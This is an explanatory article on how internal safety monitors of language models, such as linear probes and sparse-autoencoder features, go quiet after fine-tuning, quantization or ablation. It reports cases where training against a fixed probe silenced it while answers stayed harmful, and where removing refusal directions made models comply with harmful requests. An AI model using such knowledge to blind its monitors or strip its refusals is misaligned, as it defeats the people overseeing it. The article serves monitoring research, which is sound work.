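People often need less deliberate control as they practise a task, and brain scans frequently show lower activity in the regions that support this control. Chein and Schneider (2005), in *Neuroimaging studies of practice-related change*, combined their own experiment with an analysis of earlier studies and found that activity in a network of frontal and parietal regions tended to fall with practice across different kinds of task. They propose that this network helps people learn a new skill and is needed less once the skill becomes automatic.

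Poldrack argued in *Is "efficiency" a useful concept in cognitive neuroscience?* (2015) that calling the practised brain more efficient often only restates that its activity is lower. A practised person usually answers faster, for example, so a scanner that adds up activity over several seconds may record a weaker signal simply because the region was active for less time.

Lower activity can also mean that the person now does the task differently. *Human functional neuroimaging of brain changes associated with practice* (Kelly and Garavan, 2005) distinguishes redistribution from reorganisation. In redistribution, largely the same regions remain involved, but those that support attention and control become less active, which fits the idea that there is less to correct. In reorganisation, activity moves to different regions, which suggests that the person has switched to another mental process.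 A control region is then quiet because other regions are doing the task.

In *Practice-related changes in human brain functional anatomy during nonmotor learning* (1994), Raichle, Fiez and colleagues showed volunteers nouns and asked them to think of a suitable verb for each. At first, several brain regions, including parts of the frontal cortex, were more active than when the volunteers merely read the nouns aloud. After less than 15 minutes of practice with the same list, activity in those regions had dropped and activity elsewhere had changed, until the pattern resembled that of simple reading. A new list of nouns brought back the original pattern. The frontal regions had gone quiet because the familiar words no longer required them, and they could still respond when the task became difficult again.

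## Silence because the readout no longer fits the model

A component can respond to danger as strongly as before while the observer's readout shows nothing, just as a fire alarm can still detect smoke after its indicator lamp burns out. With a language model, the usual cause is further training. Training changes the activations that a probe reads, including many unrelated to safety, but the probe's weights and threshold stay fixed.

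### Translation and rotation

Suppose an update adds the same vector, Δ, to the activations of every prompt. Every score then moves by the same amount:

new score = w·(h + Δ) + b = s + w·Δ

This shifts every score by the same amount, so the ranking of the prompts stays the same. AUC depends only on that ranking, so it doesn't change either. But the threshold hasn't shifted with the scores, so all of them may now be on one side of it.

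In an invented example, a probe's scores are normally distributed around −1 for harmless prompts and +1 for dangerous ones, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each group. The probe fires above 0, catches 97.7% of the dangerous prompts, and has an AUC of 0.998. An update then lowers every score by 2. Dangerous prompts now average −1, and the probe catches only 2.3% of them. The AUC is still 0.998, and moving the threshold to −2 would restore the original performance.

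In a rotation, the direction that separates the two classes turns away from the direction that the probe reads. After a turn of θ degrees, the distance between the mean scores shrinks from 2 to 2 cos θ. If the activations are equally spread out in every direction,

AUC = Φ(2 cos θ / (0.5√2))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The AUC falls to about 0.92 at 60 degrees and to 0.5, which is chance, at 90 degrees. A new threshold cannot repair this, but a new probe can, because the classes are as far apart as before and a probe fitted to the rotated activations would again have an AUC of 0.998.

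The table covers the case where the activations rotate about the midpoint between the classes. The last column gives recall after an engineer resets the threshold to allow false alarms on 1% of harmless prompts.

| Change to the activations | AUC | Recall, old threshold | False alarms, old threshold | Recall, reset threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.998 | 97.7% | 2.3% | 95% |
| Translation by −2 | 0.998 | 2.3% | almost 0 | 95% |
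| Rotation by 60° | 0.92 | 84% | 16% | 37% |
| Rotation by 90° | 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 1% |

Only the translation silences this probe. After a 90-degree rotation, it fires on half of all prompts, whether or not they are dangerous. A fall in AUC is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a probe to go silent.

The model may still refuse harmful requests after either change if its later layers have adapted to the new activations. If an update causes the same translation whether or not it damages the safety function, the probe goes quiet in both working and failed models, so the likelihood ratio of a quiet reading is close to 1.

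### Fixed probes after ordinary updates

Duan measured how often routine updates make a fixed probe less accurate. The study covered four monitors: one for harmful requests, one for high-stakes situations, one for personal information, and one that separates unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them. Duan trained each monitor at six layers of the two models, on five random subsets of the training data, and scored it after each of the twelve updates. Some compressed versions of Gemma were not publicly available, which left 2,520 combinations.

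Five of the updates were forms of quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. The other seven used LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of additional weights. AUC fell by 0.05 or more in 1.9% of the quantization cases, 43% of the ordinary LoRA cases, and 54% of the cases with QLoRA, which fine-tunes a model that is already quantized. After fine-tuning, about one probe in seven had an AUC below 0.70, Duan's minimum for a usable probe. No probe fell that low after quantization alone.

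Duan's explanation is that quantization is designed to preserve a model's outputs and tends to preserve its activations too, while fine-tuning has no such constraint. How the company runs the model seems to matter little, since probes lost almost exactly the same accuracy whether the LoRA weights were kept separate or merged into the model.

| Monitor | Cases with an AUC drop of 0.05 or more | Median drop in AUC | Median drop in recall at 1% false alarms |
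|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 57% | 0.089 | 6.7 points |
| Harmful requests | 36% | 0.024 | 10.0 points |
| High-stakes situations | 21% | 0.014 | 11.7 points |
| Unsafe requests or safe lookalikes | 8% | 0.005 | 3.3 points |

The monitor for high-stakes situations lost the most recall, although its AUC hardly changed. The privacy monitor lost far more AUC but less recall, probably because it started as the weakest of the four and had less recall to lose. Two of the seven fine-tuning updates also trained the models to handle personal information differently, which may partly explain the large drop in its AUC. But training a model on a behaviour does not always make the corresponding monitor stale, since the monitor for unsafe requests stayed fairly accurate even after fine-tuning on refusals.

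Duan then trained new probes on the updated activations in 42 cases, and the new probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC. The updated models still represented the distinctions, but along different directions from those the old probes measured. This does not show that the models used the distinctions.

Old probes can also be repaired without new labels. Duan ran the same prompts through the old and new versions of a model and fitted a map that converts the new activations into approximations of the old ones, so that the original probe works on them. Of 216 cases, 111 needed repair, and the map repaired all of them. Duan used a lenient criterion, counting a repair as successful if it recovered half of the lost AUC or raised the AUC above 0.70. However, the monitors for harmful requests and personal information returned to about their original accuracy. Maps fitted to mismatched pairs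 of prompts made the probes much worse.

### Alarm rates at a fixed threshold

Duan did not report how often the probes fired at their original thresholds. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured this for 16 updates to public models, including new releases. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts and tested it in 18 combinations of update and dataset. After the update, the share flagged had at least doubled in ten combinations and fallen by half or more in one. The largest rise was from 1% to 15%. AUC never changed by more than 0.006, and none of the probes was stale by Duan's criteria.

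Only one of those eleven large changes was a decrease in alarms. The sample is small, and the results differed between the study's two phases, which used different kinds of update and different input formats. Even so, an engineer should not assume that an outdated probe explains a sudden silence, since outdated probes usually gave more alarms in these tests.

Shire and Kim could explain most of the changes using only the mean and standard deviation of the scores on harmless prompts. A calculation from these two numbers came within a factor of 1.5 of the measured change in 90% of 63 cases, and in 77% of the 22 cases where the alarm rate had changed substantially. A label-free check based on the same idea detected 92% of the damaged probes in the first phase, compared with 2% for a check based on AUC.

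Their results also qualify Duan's success with realignment. Realignment kept AUC high, but the false-alarm rate was still off by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases with one kind of map and in 13 of 27 with another. Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts worked better, bringing the average false-alarm rate to within 4% of its target. However, resetting corrects a translation and cannot recover a signal that has rotated out of the probe's direction.

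Compressing a model can also silence a monitor. Shire and Kim cite a concurrent study in which a harm probe with a fixed threshold fired less often after pruning, which sets some of a model's weights to zero. In that study, a probe could also keep a high AUC in a compressed model that no longer refused reliably, so an accurate probe does not prove that the safety function works.

### Probes refitted during training

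*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) shows the difference between a fixed probe and a refitted one in a single experiment. It used a probe's score as part of the signal for fine-tuning two models that readily answered harmful requests. The models were a version of Llama 3 8B without its refusal behaviour and Mistral 7B, which had never had a comparable safeguard. The probe read the models' answers and was supposed to fire on harmful ones.

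In runs where the probe stayed fixed, its scores for both harmful and harmless answers fell during training, until the average harmful answer scored below the threshold and the probe stopped flagging harmful answers. The answers remained harmful, scoring above 0.40 on StrongREJECT, a test that rates from 0 to 1 how much real help an answer gives with a harmful request. A new linear probe could still separate harmful from harmless answers, with an AUC of 0.88 on Mistral and 0.90 on Llama after training, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before.

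This is close to the translation in the invented example, but here an observer would have made the opposite mistake. The probe was meant to detect harmful conduct, so the observer would have taken its silence to mean that the training had worked.

In other runs, the researchers refitted the probe after every training step. It turned by up to about 90 degrees from its original direction but still separated harmful from harmless answers. Such angles are hard to interpret because many directions can separate the same two classes. According to Shire and Kim, Tsatsos compared the safety directions of different models and found that the angle does not reliably predict whether an old probe will keep working.

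Harmful answers became much rarer with the refitted probes, but the models seldom refused. Explicit refusals made up at most 1% of responses in the versions that the researchers selected for further tests. When a user asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the Llama model explained that a "bomb" is an exceptionally tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Other answers looked compliant but contained no usable instructions. *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals*, an earlier account of the work, also describes models that changed the subject to something harmless. The training also left many responses garbled, especially those from Mistral.

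A model that answers a harmful request with a fajita recipe has not carried out the request, so its safety function has worked. A count of explicit refusals would still record a failure, and a monitor for signs of an upcoming refusal might well be quiet. The models also seemed not to depend on the usual internal signal for refusal. Removing the refusal direction raised their StrongREJECT scores by at most 0.07, whereas it raised the standard Llama model's score from 0.09 to 0.76.

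Refitting does not remove the need to check what a reading means. In another answer, the Llama model turned a harmful request into a dessert recipe. A new probe rated the recipe harmless on average but gave its highest scores to the word "bomb". An observer who looked only at the highest score could have mistaken the recipe for a harmful answer.

### Probes that work across models

Refitting takes labelled data, so engineers would prefer a probe that keeps working when the model changes. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, describe each prompt or answer by its position relative to several hundred fixed examples, called anchors. If u stands for the activations on the text to be monitored and v for those on an anchor, the position is the angle between them:

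angle = arccos(u·v / (|u| |v|))

This gives one number per anchor regardless of model size, so a probe trained on these numbers in one model can run unchanged on another. In the main version, u and v combine the activations from all layers.

Bakker and Louizos trained such probes on some models and applied them to others. For each target model, they chose the source model by how well its probes did on the remaining models. On average, the transferred probes kept at least 85% of the above-chance AUC of probes trained on the target model itself. Safety monitoring was the hardest of the three settings. On one set of prompts, AUC fell from 0.95 with a probe trained on the same model to 0.86 with one trained on another model. Recall at a low false-alarm rate fell further than AUC.

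The anchored probes also degraded less after the models were fine-tuned. Following Duan's design, Bakker and Louizos fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on refusals and left the probes unchanged. On the larger model, standard probes lost between 0.05 and 0.08 of AUC, and anchored probes lost about 0.01 at most. On the smaller model, standard probes lost 0.08 to 0.10 and anchored probes lost 0.03 to 0.04.

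It is less clear why the anchored probes stayed more accurate after updates. If an update rotated all activations together, recomputing the anchors with the updated model should help, because it would preserve the angles between prompts and anchors. But recomputing them made little difference to the probes that read several layers, or made those probes worse. On the larger model, anchored probes that read a single layer lost more accuracy than standard probes, so much of the advantage may come from combining layers.

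Probes transferred from one model to another sometimes fail completely. One transferred probe, which predicted whether a model would solve a mathematics problem, was close to chance on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, with an AUC of 0.52. A probe trained on GPT-OSS-20B itself reached about 0.79, so the model did contain the information. An observer with only the transferred probe could not have known this from its scores.

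### Features that respond to different inputs

Features from a sparse autoencoder can become outdated much as probes can. They can also go silent suddenly, because many autoencoders set a feature to zero unless its input exceeds a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1 and an update lowers the input from 1.05 to 0.98. The input falls by about 7%, but the readout falls from 1.05 to 0.

In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on several tasks and kept the original autoencoder. The cosine similarity between old and new activations, which is 1 when they point in exactly the same direction, stayed at 0.96 or above, but the similarity between old and new feature readings fell as low as 0.56. Fine-tuning on refusals produced a similar gap in the late layer that Chopra measured, with 0.98 for the activations and 0.71 for the features.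 A small change in the direction of the activations can therefore produce a large change in the feature readings.

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Feature Drift* that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features are active, rather than creating new ones. They compared base models, which are trained only to predict text, with chat models fine-tuned from them. Autoencoders trained on the base models reconstructed the chat models' activations nearly as well as those trained on the chat models. But on tokens where the two models' activations differed noticeably, only 10% to 50% of the features active in either model were active in both.

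Refusal is one example. Galichin and colleagues listed the 64 features that responded most strongly to harmful instructions compared with harmless ones, first in the base version of Gemma-2-2B and then in the chat version. Only five features were on both lists. An observer who watched only the features on the base model's list would have missed the other 59 on the chat model's list. Some features on the base model's list may also have become quieter as the model learned to refuse.

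The new features also affected behaviour. Galichin and colleagues used the chat model's list to build an approximate refusal direction. Removing this direction from the chat model lowered the share of safe responses to harmful instructions from 100% to about 10%. Removing a direction built from the base model's list lowered the share only to about 70%.

Reinforcement learning can also change feature readings. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tracked one model with a fixed autoencoder and found that the overlap between its active features and the original ones fell steadily from 1 to 0.72. The autoencoder's reconstruction error hardly changed, which suggests the autoencoder still described the model about as well as before, but the model was using a different mix of features.

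A large rise in the error would suggest that the readout is broken. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports such a case in CLIP, a family of models that relate images to text. After standard fine-tuning, the original autoencoder lost about 80% of its features, and its error was larger than if it had always guessed the average activation. The paper describes the concepts as erased. But with an error this large, the missing features may be better evidence that the autoencoder no longer fits the model than that the model has lost the concepts.

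### Features missing from the dictionary

An autoencoder's dictionary holds a limited number of features learned from training data, so it may lack a feature for a danger that was rare in that data. A monitor that relies on the dictionary will then stay quiet when the danger arises, whether or not the safety function works. Only a test on known dangerous cases is likely to reveal the gap.

Training data affects how well an autoencoder reconstructs the refusal direction. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) measured this in a Gemma chat model. An autoencoder trained on the base model reached a cosine similarity of 0.86, and one with further training on chat data reached 0.98. The square of the similarity is the share of the direction's squared length that the reconstruction captures, so the first autoencoder missed about 26% and the second about 4%.

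A small selection of features can miss much more. The 64 features from Galichin and colleagues' chat model gave a similarity of only 0.51, so they left out about 74% of the refusal direction. Removing the part they captured still made most responses to harmful instructions unsafe. A reading from those features would therefore have covered much of what mattered for refusal in this model, but nobody could have known that from the similarity alone.

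## Silence because other parts do the work

A control component in a language model may have gone quiet, and the readout may be accurate, while other components keep the model refusing harmful requests. Similarly, if one sprinkler in a room is stuck but the sprinklers around it can put out a fire, an inspector who tests only the stuck one would be wrong to conclude that the room is unprotected. To study how much of a component's work the rest of a model can do, researchers ablate the component and measure what changes.

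### Direct and total effects

A language model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Every component adds its output to the residual stream, so a token's score is approximately a sum of contributions from the components. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) distinguish two effects of changing one component. The direct effect is the change in the score when all other components keep their original outputs. The total effect also includes changes from later components recomputing their outputs.

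Suppose an attention head, a part of a layer that brings in information from earlier tokens, adds 2.0 to the score of the correct token. Ablating it has a direct effect of −2.0. If the later components recompute and the score falls by only 0.6, the total effect is −0.6. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the difference:

self-repair = total effect − direct effect = −0.6 − (−2.0) = 1.4

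Changes elsewhere in the model made up for 1.4 of the 2.0 that this head used to contribute, or 70%. An engineer who knew only the head's former contribution and that it had gone quiet would estimate a loss of 2.0, more than three times the actual loss of 0.6.

Ablation only approximates what happens when a component goes quiet after an update. It leaves the model's weights unchanged, while further training changes many of them at once. Other components may learn to do the quiet component's work, or the training may damage them too.

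### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Researchers first noticed self-repair in a grammar task. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-2 Small unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the next word should be "Mary". The model scored the correct name above the other name 99.3% of the time, and the average difference was 3.56. Wang and colleagues traced most of this ability to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, including a few "name movers" that copy the correct name to the output.

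Wang and colleagues ablated a head by replacing its output with its average over similar sentences that contained three unrelated names. This removes the information about which name is correct but keeps the information that a name belongs there. When they ablated the name movers, other heads that normally did little of this copying took it over. They called these heads backup name movers. They also found two heads that lowered the correct name's score in the intact model, and speculated that these two heads reduce the penalty for confident mistakes.

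One proposed explanation for the backups was dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to rely on any one of them. McGrath and colleagues tested this explanation on a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla that was trained without dropout. They gave the model 1,209 prompts that required factual knowledge, such as which sport a player is known for, and replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts.

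The model still repaired itself, so dropout is not necessary for the effect. In some cases a later attention layer contributed more than before, which McGrath and colleagues named the Hydra effect after the monster that regrows its heads. Some late MLP layers, which process each token separately, had been lowering the score of the model's preferred token and now lowered it less. In the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

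It is unclear why training would produce this capacity to compensate for an ablated layer. A model in normal use never has a layer ablated, so the capacity looks like a waste of parameters. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself may occasionally break components, which would reward robustness.

### Self-repair on ordinary text

Tests on names and facts are narrow, so Rushing and Nanda ablated individual heads in several families of models on ordinary text. For Pythia-1B, they used a million tokens from its training data. They focused on the 2% of tokens on which each head contributed most, and found self-repair for many heads in the later layers.

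The repair was usually incomplete, and it varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the original loss, so removing a head improved the prediction. An average repair of 70% is therefore weak evidence of how a model will handle any particular request.

Some of this repair involves no backup component at all. Before computing the final scores, the model divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to its overall size. Removing a head often makes the stream smaller, so the model then divides by a smaller number S′, which enlarges everything that remains:

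change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × direct effect

If a token has a score of 10, a head contributes 0.5 of it, and S is 2% larger than S′, removing the head changes the score by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31 instead of −0.5. Normalisation makes up for 38% of the loss, even though no other component changes its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat this figure as a rough indication because the individual percentages were erratic.

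They also found neurons that normally cancel part of what an earlier head contributes. Ablating the head weakens the cancellation, which looks like repair. A few neurons often accounted for much of this effect, but they differed between prompts. For one head in a smaller Pythia model, no neuron ranked among the top ten for repair on more than 16% of the tokens examined. An engineer therefore could not simply monitor a fixed list of backup neurons.

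### Opposition in the intact model

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation is a Dose* that much of what looks like self-repair is this kind of cancellation. They asked four models from different families whether simple factual statements were true or false. In each model, they found a "core" of one or two neurons responsible for 53% to 57% of the model's preference for the correct answer.

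Ahmad and colleagues varied the strength of the core's signal, λ, whereas an ordinary ablation shows only what happens when a component's signal is replaced. At λ = 1 the core is intact. At λ = 0 its signal no longer distinguishes the true statement from a matching false one, and at λ = −1 the signal has the value that belongs to the opposite answer. At each strength, they measured how much the later components contributed to the correct answer.

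A backup that switches on when the core fails should stay at its usual level until the signal is weak enough and then rise. Most contributions instead followed a straight line:

contribution = a + γλ

Here a is the contribution when the core carries no signal, and γ is the slope. Of the 81 components that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. Ahmad and colleagues call components with a negative slope "counterweights". Lines fitted at λ = 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at the strengths in between, with a median error of 9% of each component's range.

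One neuron in Gemma reduced the model's preference for the correct answer by 2.1 when the core was intact, but increased it by as much as 3.9 when the core's signal was reversed. The neuron pushed against the core's effect throughout, so it raised the preference for the correct answer once the core favoured the wrong one. On the grammar task in GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads that the test could reach followed a straight line, and all seven were counterweights.

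The hypothetical head that adds 2.0 shows why ordinary ablation cannot tell a cancelling component from an idle backup. The table gives the combined contribution to the score from the head and one other component.

| Components present | The other component cancels 70% of the head's output | The other component is an idle backup |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| Only the other component | 0 | 1.4 |
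| Only the head | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

Removing the head causes a drop of 0.6 in either model. After the removal, 1.4 remains in the model with the backup, but nothing remains in the model with cancellation. Seventy per cent self-repair therefore does not show that a model has a backup.

The results weaken the case for dormant components that switch on in an emergency, but not the case for reserves in general. A component counts as a counterweight if its slope is negative, whatever it contributes in the intact model. A component with a = 1.4 and γ = −1.4 contributes 0 when the core is intact and 1.4 when the core's signal is gone, so it acts as a backup even though it follows the straight line exactly.

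Ahmad and colleagues tested one task, read at a single token, and chose components linked to words about truth and falsehood, so the share of counterweights they found may not apply to other components. They also found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, far below Rushing and Nanda's figure of roughly 30%. The different interventions may account for the gap, since replacing a signal with its opposite need not shrink the residual stream as removing it often does.

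### Two kinds of refusal

None of these experiments measured refusal. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, studied it in Gemma-2-9B-IT. They used two kinds of prompts that the model normally declines, harmful requests and questions about the model itself, such as "What is your system prompt?" For each kind, they used a sparse autoencoder at layer 20 to find the 250 features whose activity rose most compared with neutral questions, then set those features to zero.

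Refusal was measured in two ways. A simple program searched for typical refusal phrases, and a language model, GPT-4o-mini, judged whether each response was a formal refusal, a deflection (such as a change of subject) or neither.

| Requests | Features removed | Refusals by phrase test | Refusals by judge | Deflections by judge | Neither, by judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | None | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
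| Harmful | Harm-related | 55% | 70% | 5% | 25% |
| About the model | None | 100% | 65% | 35% | 0% |
| About the model | Self-reference | 35% | 40% | 50% | 10% |

With the harm-related features removed, the model still refused 100% of questions about itself on the phrase test. With the self-reference features removed, it still refused 95% of harmful requests. Removing random features had no effect. A monitor for one kind of refusal can therefore go quiet while the model still produces the other kind.

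The two measures give different estimates of how much was lost. By the phrase test, the model stopped refusing 45% of harmful requests, but the judge classified only 25% of the responses as neither refusals nor deflections. For questions about the model, the figures were 65% and 10%. Ablation often changed how the model declined. When Khindkar and Povarova removed harm-related features at layer 31, some responses changed from "I cannot provide instructions" to impersonal warnings that the request was dangerous. The phrase test can miss refusals in unfamiliar wording, just as a count of explicit refusals would miss the fajita recipe.

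A model's wording can also change while its decision stays the same. Khindkar and Povarova added the direction for harmful requests to the model's activations as it responded to questions about itself. Words and phrases typical of safety refusals rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, yet the model still refused more than 80% of the time.

The judge's measure is more relevant to a safety function defined by behaviour, but its estimate is imprecise. The judge rated responses to 20 harmful requests, so 25% means five responses, with a standard 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 47%. The judge also scored compliance from 0 to 5. The average score rose by 0.85 after the harm-related ablation and by 0.20 after the self-reference ablation. The second increase is too small to distinguish from zero with so few prompts.

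The result also depended on the layer. Removing 250 harm-related features at layer 9 raised compliance with harmful requests by only 0.05. At layer 31, it raised compliance by 0.75 and also made the model more willing to answer questions about itself. Silence in the layer-9 features would be very weak evidence of failure, either because later layers can work without them or because they never influenced refusal much. Silence at layer 20 would be concerning, although the model would probably still decline most harmful requests.

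The experiment did not measure direct effects, so it cannot show how much of the surviving refusal was self-repair. Other components may have compensated for the ablation, or they may already have been producing most of the refusal before it.

### A shared direction with separate parts

Different kinds of refusal may still depend on a common mechanism. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared refusals of unsafe requests with refusals of questions that have no known answer. They wrote 213 sets of four prompts, and the prompts within each set shared a topic and had a similar form. Each set contained an unanswerable question, an unsafe request, and a version of each that the model should answer. All six models in the study gave the expected kind of response to every prompt.

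For each kind of refusal, Son and colleagues averaged the difference in activations between prompts the model refused and their answerable versions. At the layer where the two resulting directions agreed most, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79, so most of each direction was common to both kinds. The parts specific to each kind were clearly visible only in the last layers, where one was associated with words about uncertainty or availability and the other with words about law and privacy. Son and colleagues conclude that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies its reasons.

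Probes transferred better from safety refusals to knowledge refusals than the other way around. A probe trained on safety refusals classified 80% to 86% of the knowledge prompts correctly, but one trained on knowledge refusals classified only 58% to 63% of the safety prompts correctly, not far above the 50% expected by chance. An engineer who used the knowledge probe to watch for safety refusals would therefore miss many of them, even though the two kinds of refusal have much in common.

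Khindkar and Povarova found a cosine similarity of only 0.25 between their two directions in Gemma-2-9B-IT, a model that Son and colleagues also tested. The studies are hard to compare directly because they used different kinds of refusal and different ways of computing the directions, and Khindkar and Povarova fitted theirs to only ten prompts per category.

A shared direction could be a single point of failure for refusal, even if so many components contribute to it that losing one matters little. When Galichin and colleagues removed an approximate refusal direction from a smaller Gemma model, most of its responses to harmful instructions became unsafe.

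### Safety and general ability

If safety occupied its own region of a model, an engineer could watch only that region. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for such a region in five Llama and Qwen models. They compared each base model's weights with those of its safety-trained version to find the main directions of change. They then fine-tuned the safety-trained models on either mathematics problems or harmful answers to see whether the harmful training changed the weights mostly along those directions.

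The same share of the weight changes fell along the safety directions whether the models were trained on mathematics or on harmful data. Keeping only the part along the safety directions improved mathematics more than keeping an equal share along random directions, and it also made harmful training more harmful. In another test, Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned the models on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful data, then removed the part of the change along the safety directions. Harmfulness fell, but so did accuracy in mathematics. They conclude that safety is entangled with general learning.

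They found a similar overlap in activations, where two sets of harmful prompts did not consistently have more in common with each other than with mathematics prompts. A linear probe could still tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. For example, if all harmful prompts lie at +1 on a line and all harmless prompts at −1, the two groups overlap completely by this measure because they occupy the same line, but a threshold at 0 separates them perfectly.

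The findings make it less likely that a model has lost its whole safety function when one small component is silent. They do not show that the model has spare capacity. A refusal signal could be distributed across ten components that each contribute a tenth of it, but if none can compensate for another, losing one weakens the signal by a tenth.

### Confidence when redundancy is unknown

An engineer who finds a control component quiet during a demand rarely knows how much of its work other components can do. In the invented company's systems, a quiet reading during a demand raised the probability of failure from 5% to 32%, because only 10% of working systems were quiet. If other components can do much of the work, 60% of working systems might be quiet even during a demand, and a quiet reading would raise the probability only to 7.3%.

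Suppose the engineer thinks these two cases equally likely. On average, 35% of working systems would then be quiet. Out of 1,000 systems, about 333 would be working and quiet, and the same 45 as before would be failed and quiet, so the probability of failure given a quiet reading is about 12%. This is below the midpoint of 7.3% and 32% because a quiet reading also makes high redundancy more likely. It is more than double the original 5%, but far too low to show that the system has failed.

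A system that still works may have lost some of its margin. Suppose a model refuses whenever its refusal score is above 1.0, and the score comes from the head and idle backup in the table. With both working, the score is 2.0. When the head goes quiet, the backup keeps the score at 1.4, and the model still refuses. If the backup also fails, the score drops to 0 and the model stops refusing. A test that recorded only whether the model refused would have shown no change after the first loss.

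## Monitors that never influenced behaviour

In the building with the fire alarm, the smoke sensor is not connected to the sprinklers, so they still put out a fire if the sensor fails. Similarly, a component of a neural network may detect danger accurately without affecting the system's behaviour. If it goes quiet, other components don't need to compensate.

Switching off a probe that only reads a model's activations cannot change the model's answers, although a company that relies on the probe to block answers would no longer block them. Removing the signal that the probe reads could change the answers if the model uses that signal.

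A monitor that has no influence on behaviour cannot cause a failure by going quiet. Its silence can still be evidence of a failure if both have a common cause, such as an update that damages the monitor and the refusal mechanism together. Without a common cause, the monitor is quiet equally often in working and failed systems, so its silence is not evidence of failure (the likelihood ratio is 1).

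### An agent with unused monitors

In *Self-Monitoring Benefits from Structural Integration*, Xie (2026) trained a small agent by reinforcement learning in a ring-shaped world with five sources of food and two predators. The agent can move left or right, or stay still. It gains 1 point for eating and loses 5 when a predator catches it.

Xie added three modules for self-monitoring. The first estimates the agent's confidence, measures surprise, and divides attention between the fast and slow parts of the network. The second predicts the agent's internal state five steps ahead. The third produces a "felt duration", which adjusts how much the agent values later rewards. The network receives the modules' outputs as additional inputs, but nothing forces it to use them.

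Xie trained each version of the agent 20 times from different random starting points and measured the food eaten per death. After 10,000 steps in the standard world, agents averaged 0.75 with the modules, 0.74 without them, and 0.86 with a larger network and no modules. None of the differences was statistically significant. The modules also brought no significant benefit in a two-dimensional world, in a world with changing conditions, or after 50,000 steps.

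The modules' outputs had become almost constant. Confidence could range from 0 to 1, but in the run that Xie examined most closely it stayed near 0.47, with a standard deviation of 0.002. In that run, surprise levelled off within about 200 steps and did not change when the agent died. The standard deviation of confidence was below 0.006 in all 20 runs.

To see whether the outputs affected decisions, Xie changed them one at a time by 0.5 and compared the probabilities of the agent's actions before and after. The measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

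KL = Σ p(a) ln(p(a) / q(a))

Here p(a) is the original probability of an action, q(a) is its probability after the change, and the sum covers all the actions. The result is 0 if the probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. Suppose the agent moves left, stays or moves right with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and a change makes them 40%, 40% and 20%. The KL divergence is then about 0.025. Changing the confidence output by 0.5, about a hundred times its largest standard deviation in any run, gave an average KL divergence below 0.00001. In the same example, moving 0.2 percentage points from left to staying would give a divergence of about 0.00001.

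The test could miss an influence that passes through the agent's internal state. As Xie describes it, the test recomputed only the policy head, the last part of the network, which converts that state into action probabilities. The modules' outputs enter at the beginning of the network.

Xie's explanation is that the outputs were redundant because the modules compute them from the agent's internal state, which already reflects what the agent has observed. The agent therefore had little to gain in training from giving them any weight. The outputs also hardly varied, so they carried almost no information about danger. This makes the experiment an example of harmless silence, but not of an agent failing to use an accurate danger signal.

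### Monitors on the decision path

Xie then redesigned the agent so that its behaviour depended on the modules. Confidence determined how strongly training encouraged exploration, and surprise made the fast and slow parts of the network exchange information. The predicted future state went directly into the policy head. The table gives the results after 50,000 steps in a harder world, where the predators' speed changed, some food was poisonous and the agent's observations were noisy.

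| Agent | Food eaten per death (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| Modules as additional inputs | 0.90 ± 0.20 |
| Modules on the decision path | 1.08 ± 0.35 |
| No modules | 1.03 ± 0.32 |
| No modules, larger network | 1.18 ± 0.40 |

The redesigned agent did better than the original in 13 of 20 runs. Cohen's d, the difference between the means divided by the typical spread of the results, was 0.62. This is a medium to large effect, but the p-value was 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The redesigned agent was not significantly better than the agent with no modules (d = 0.15, p = 0.67).

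Even the improvement over the original design may have little to do with self-monitoring. The redesign doubled the number of inputs to the policy head, and a larger network with no modules did at least as well. Xie suggests that unused modules may do slight harm because their training objectives compete with the agent's main task, and that the redesign removed this harm. The evidence for the harm is weak, since the original agent did not differ significantly from the one without modules (p = 0.14).

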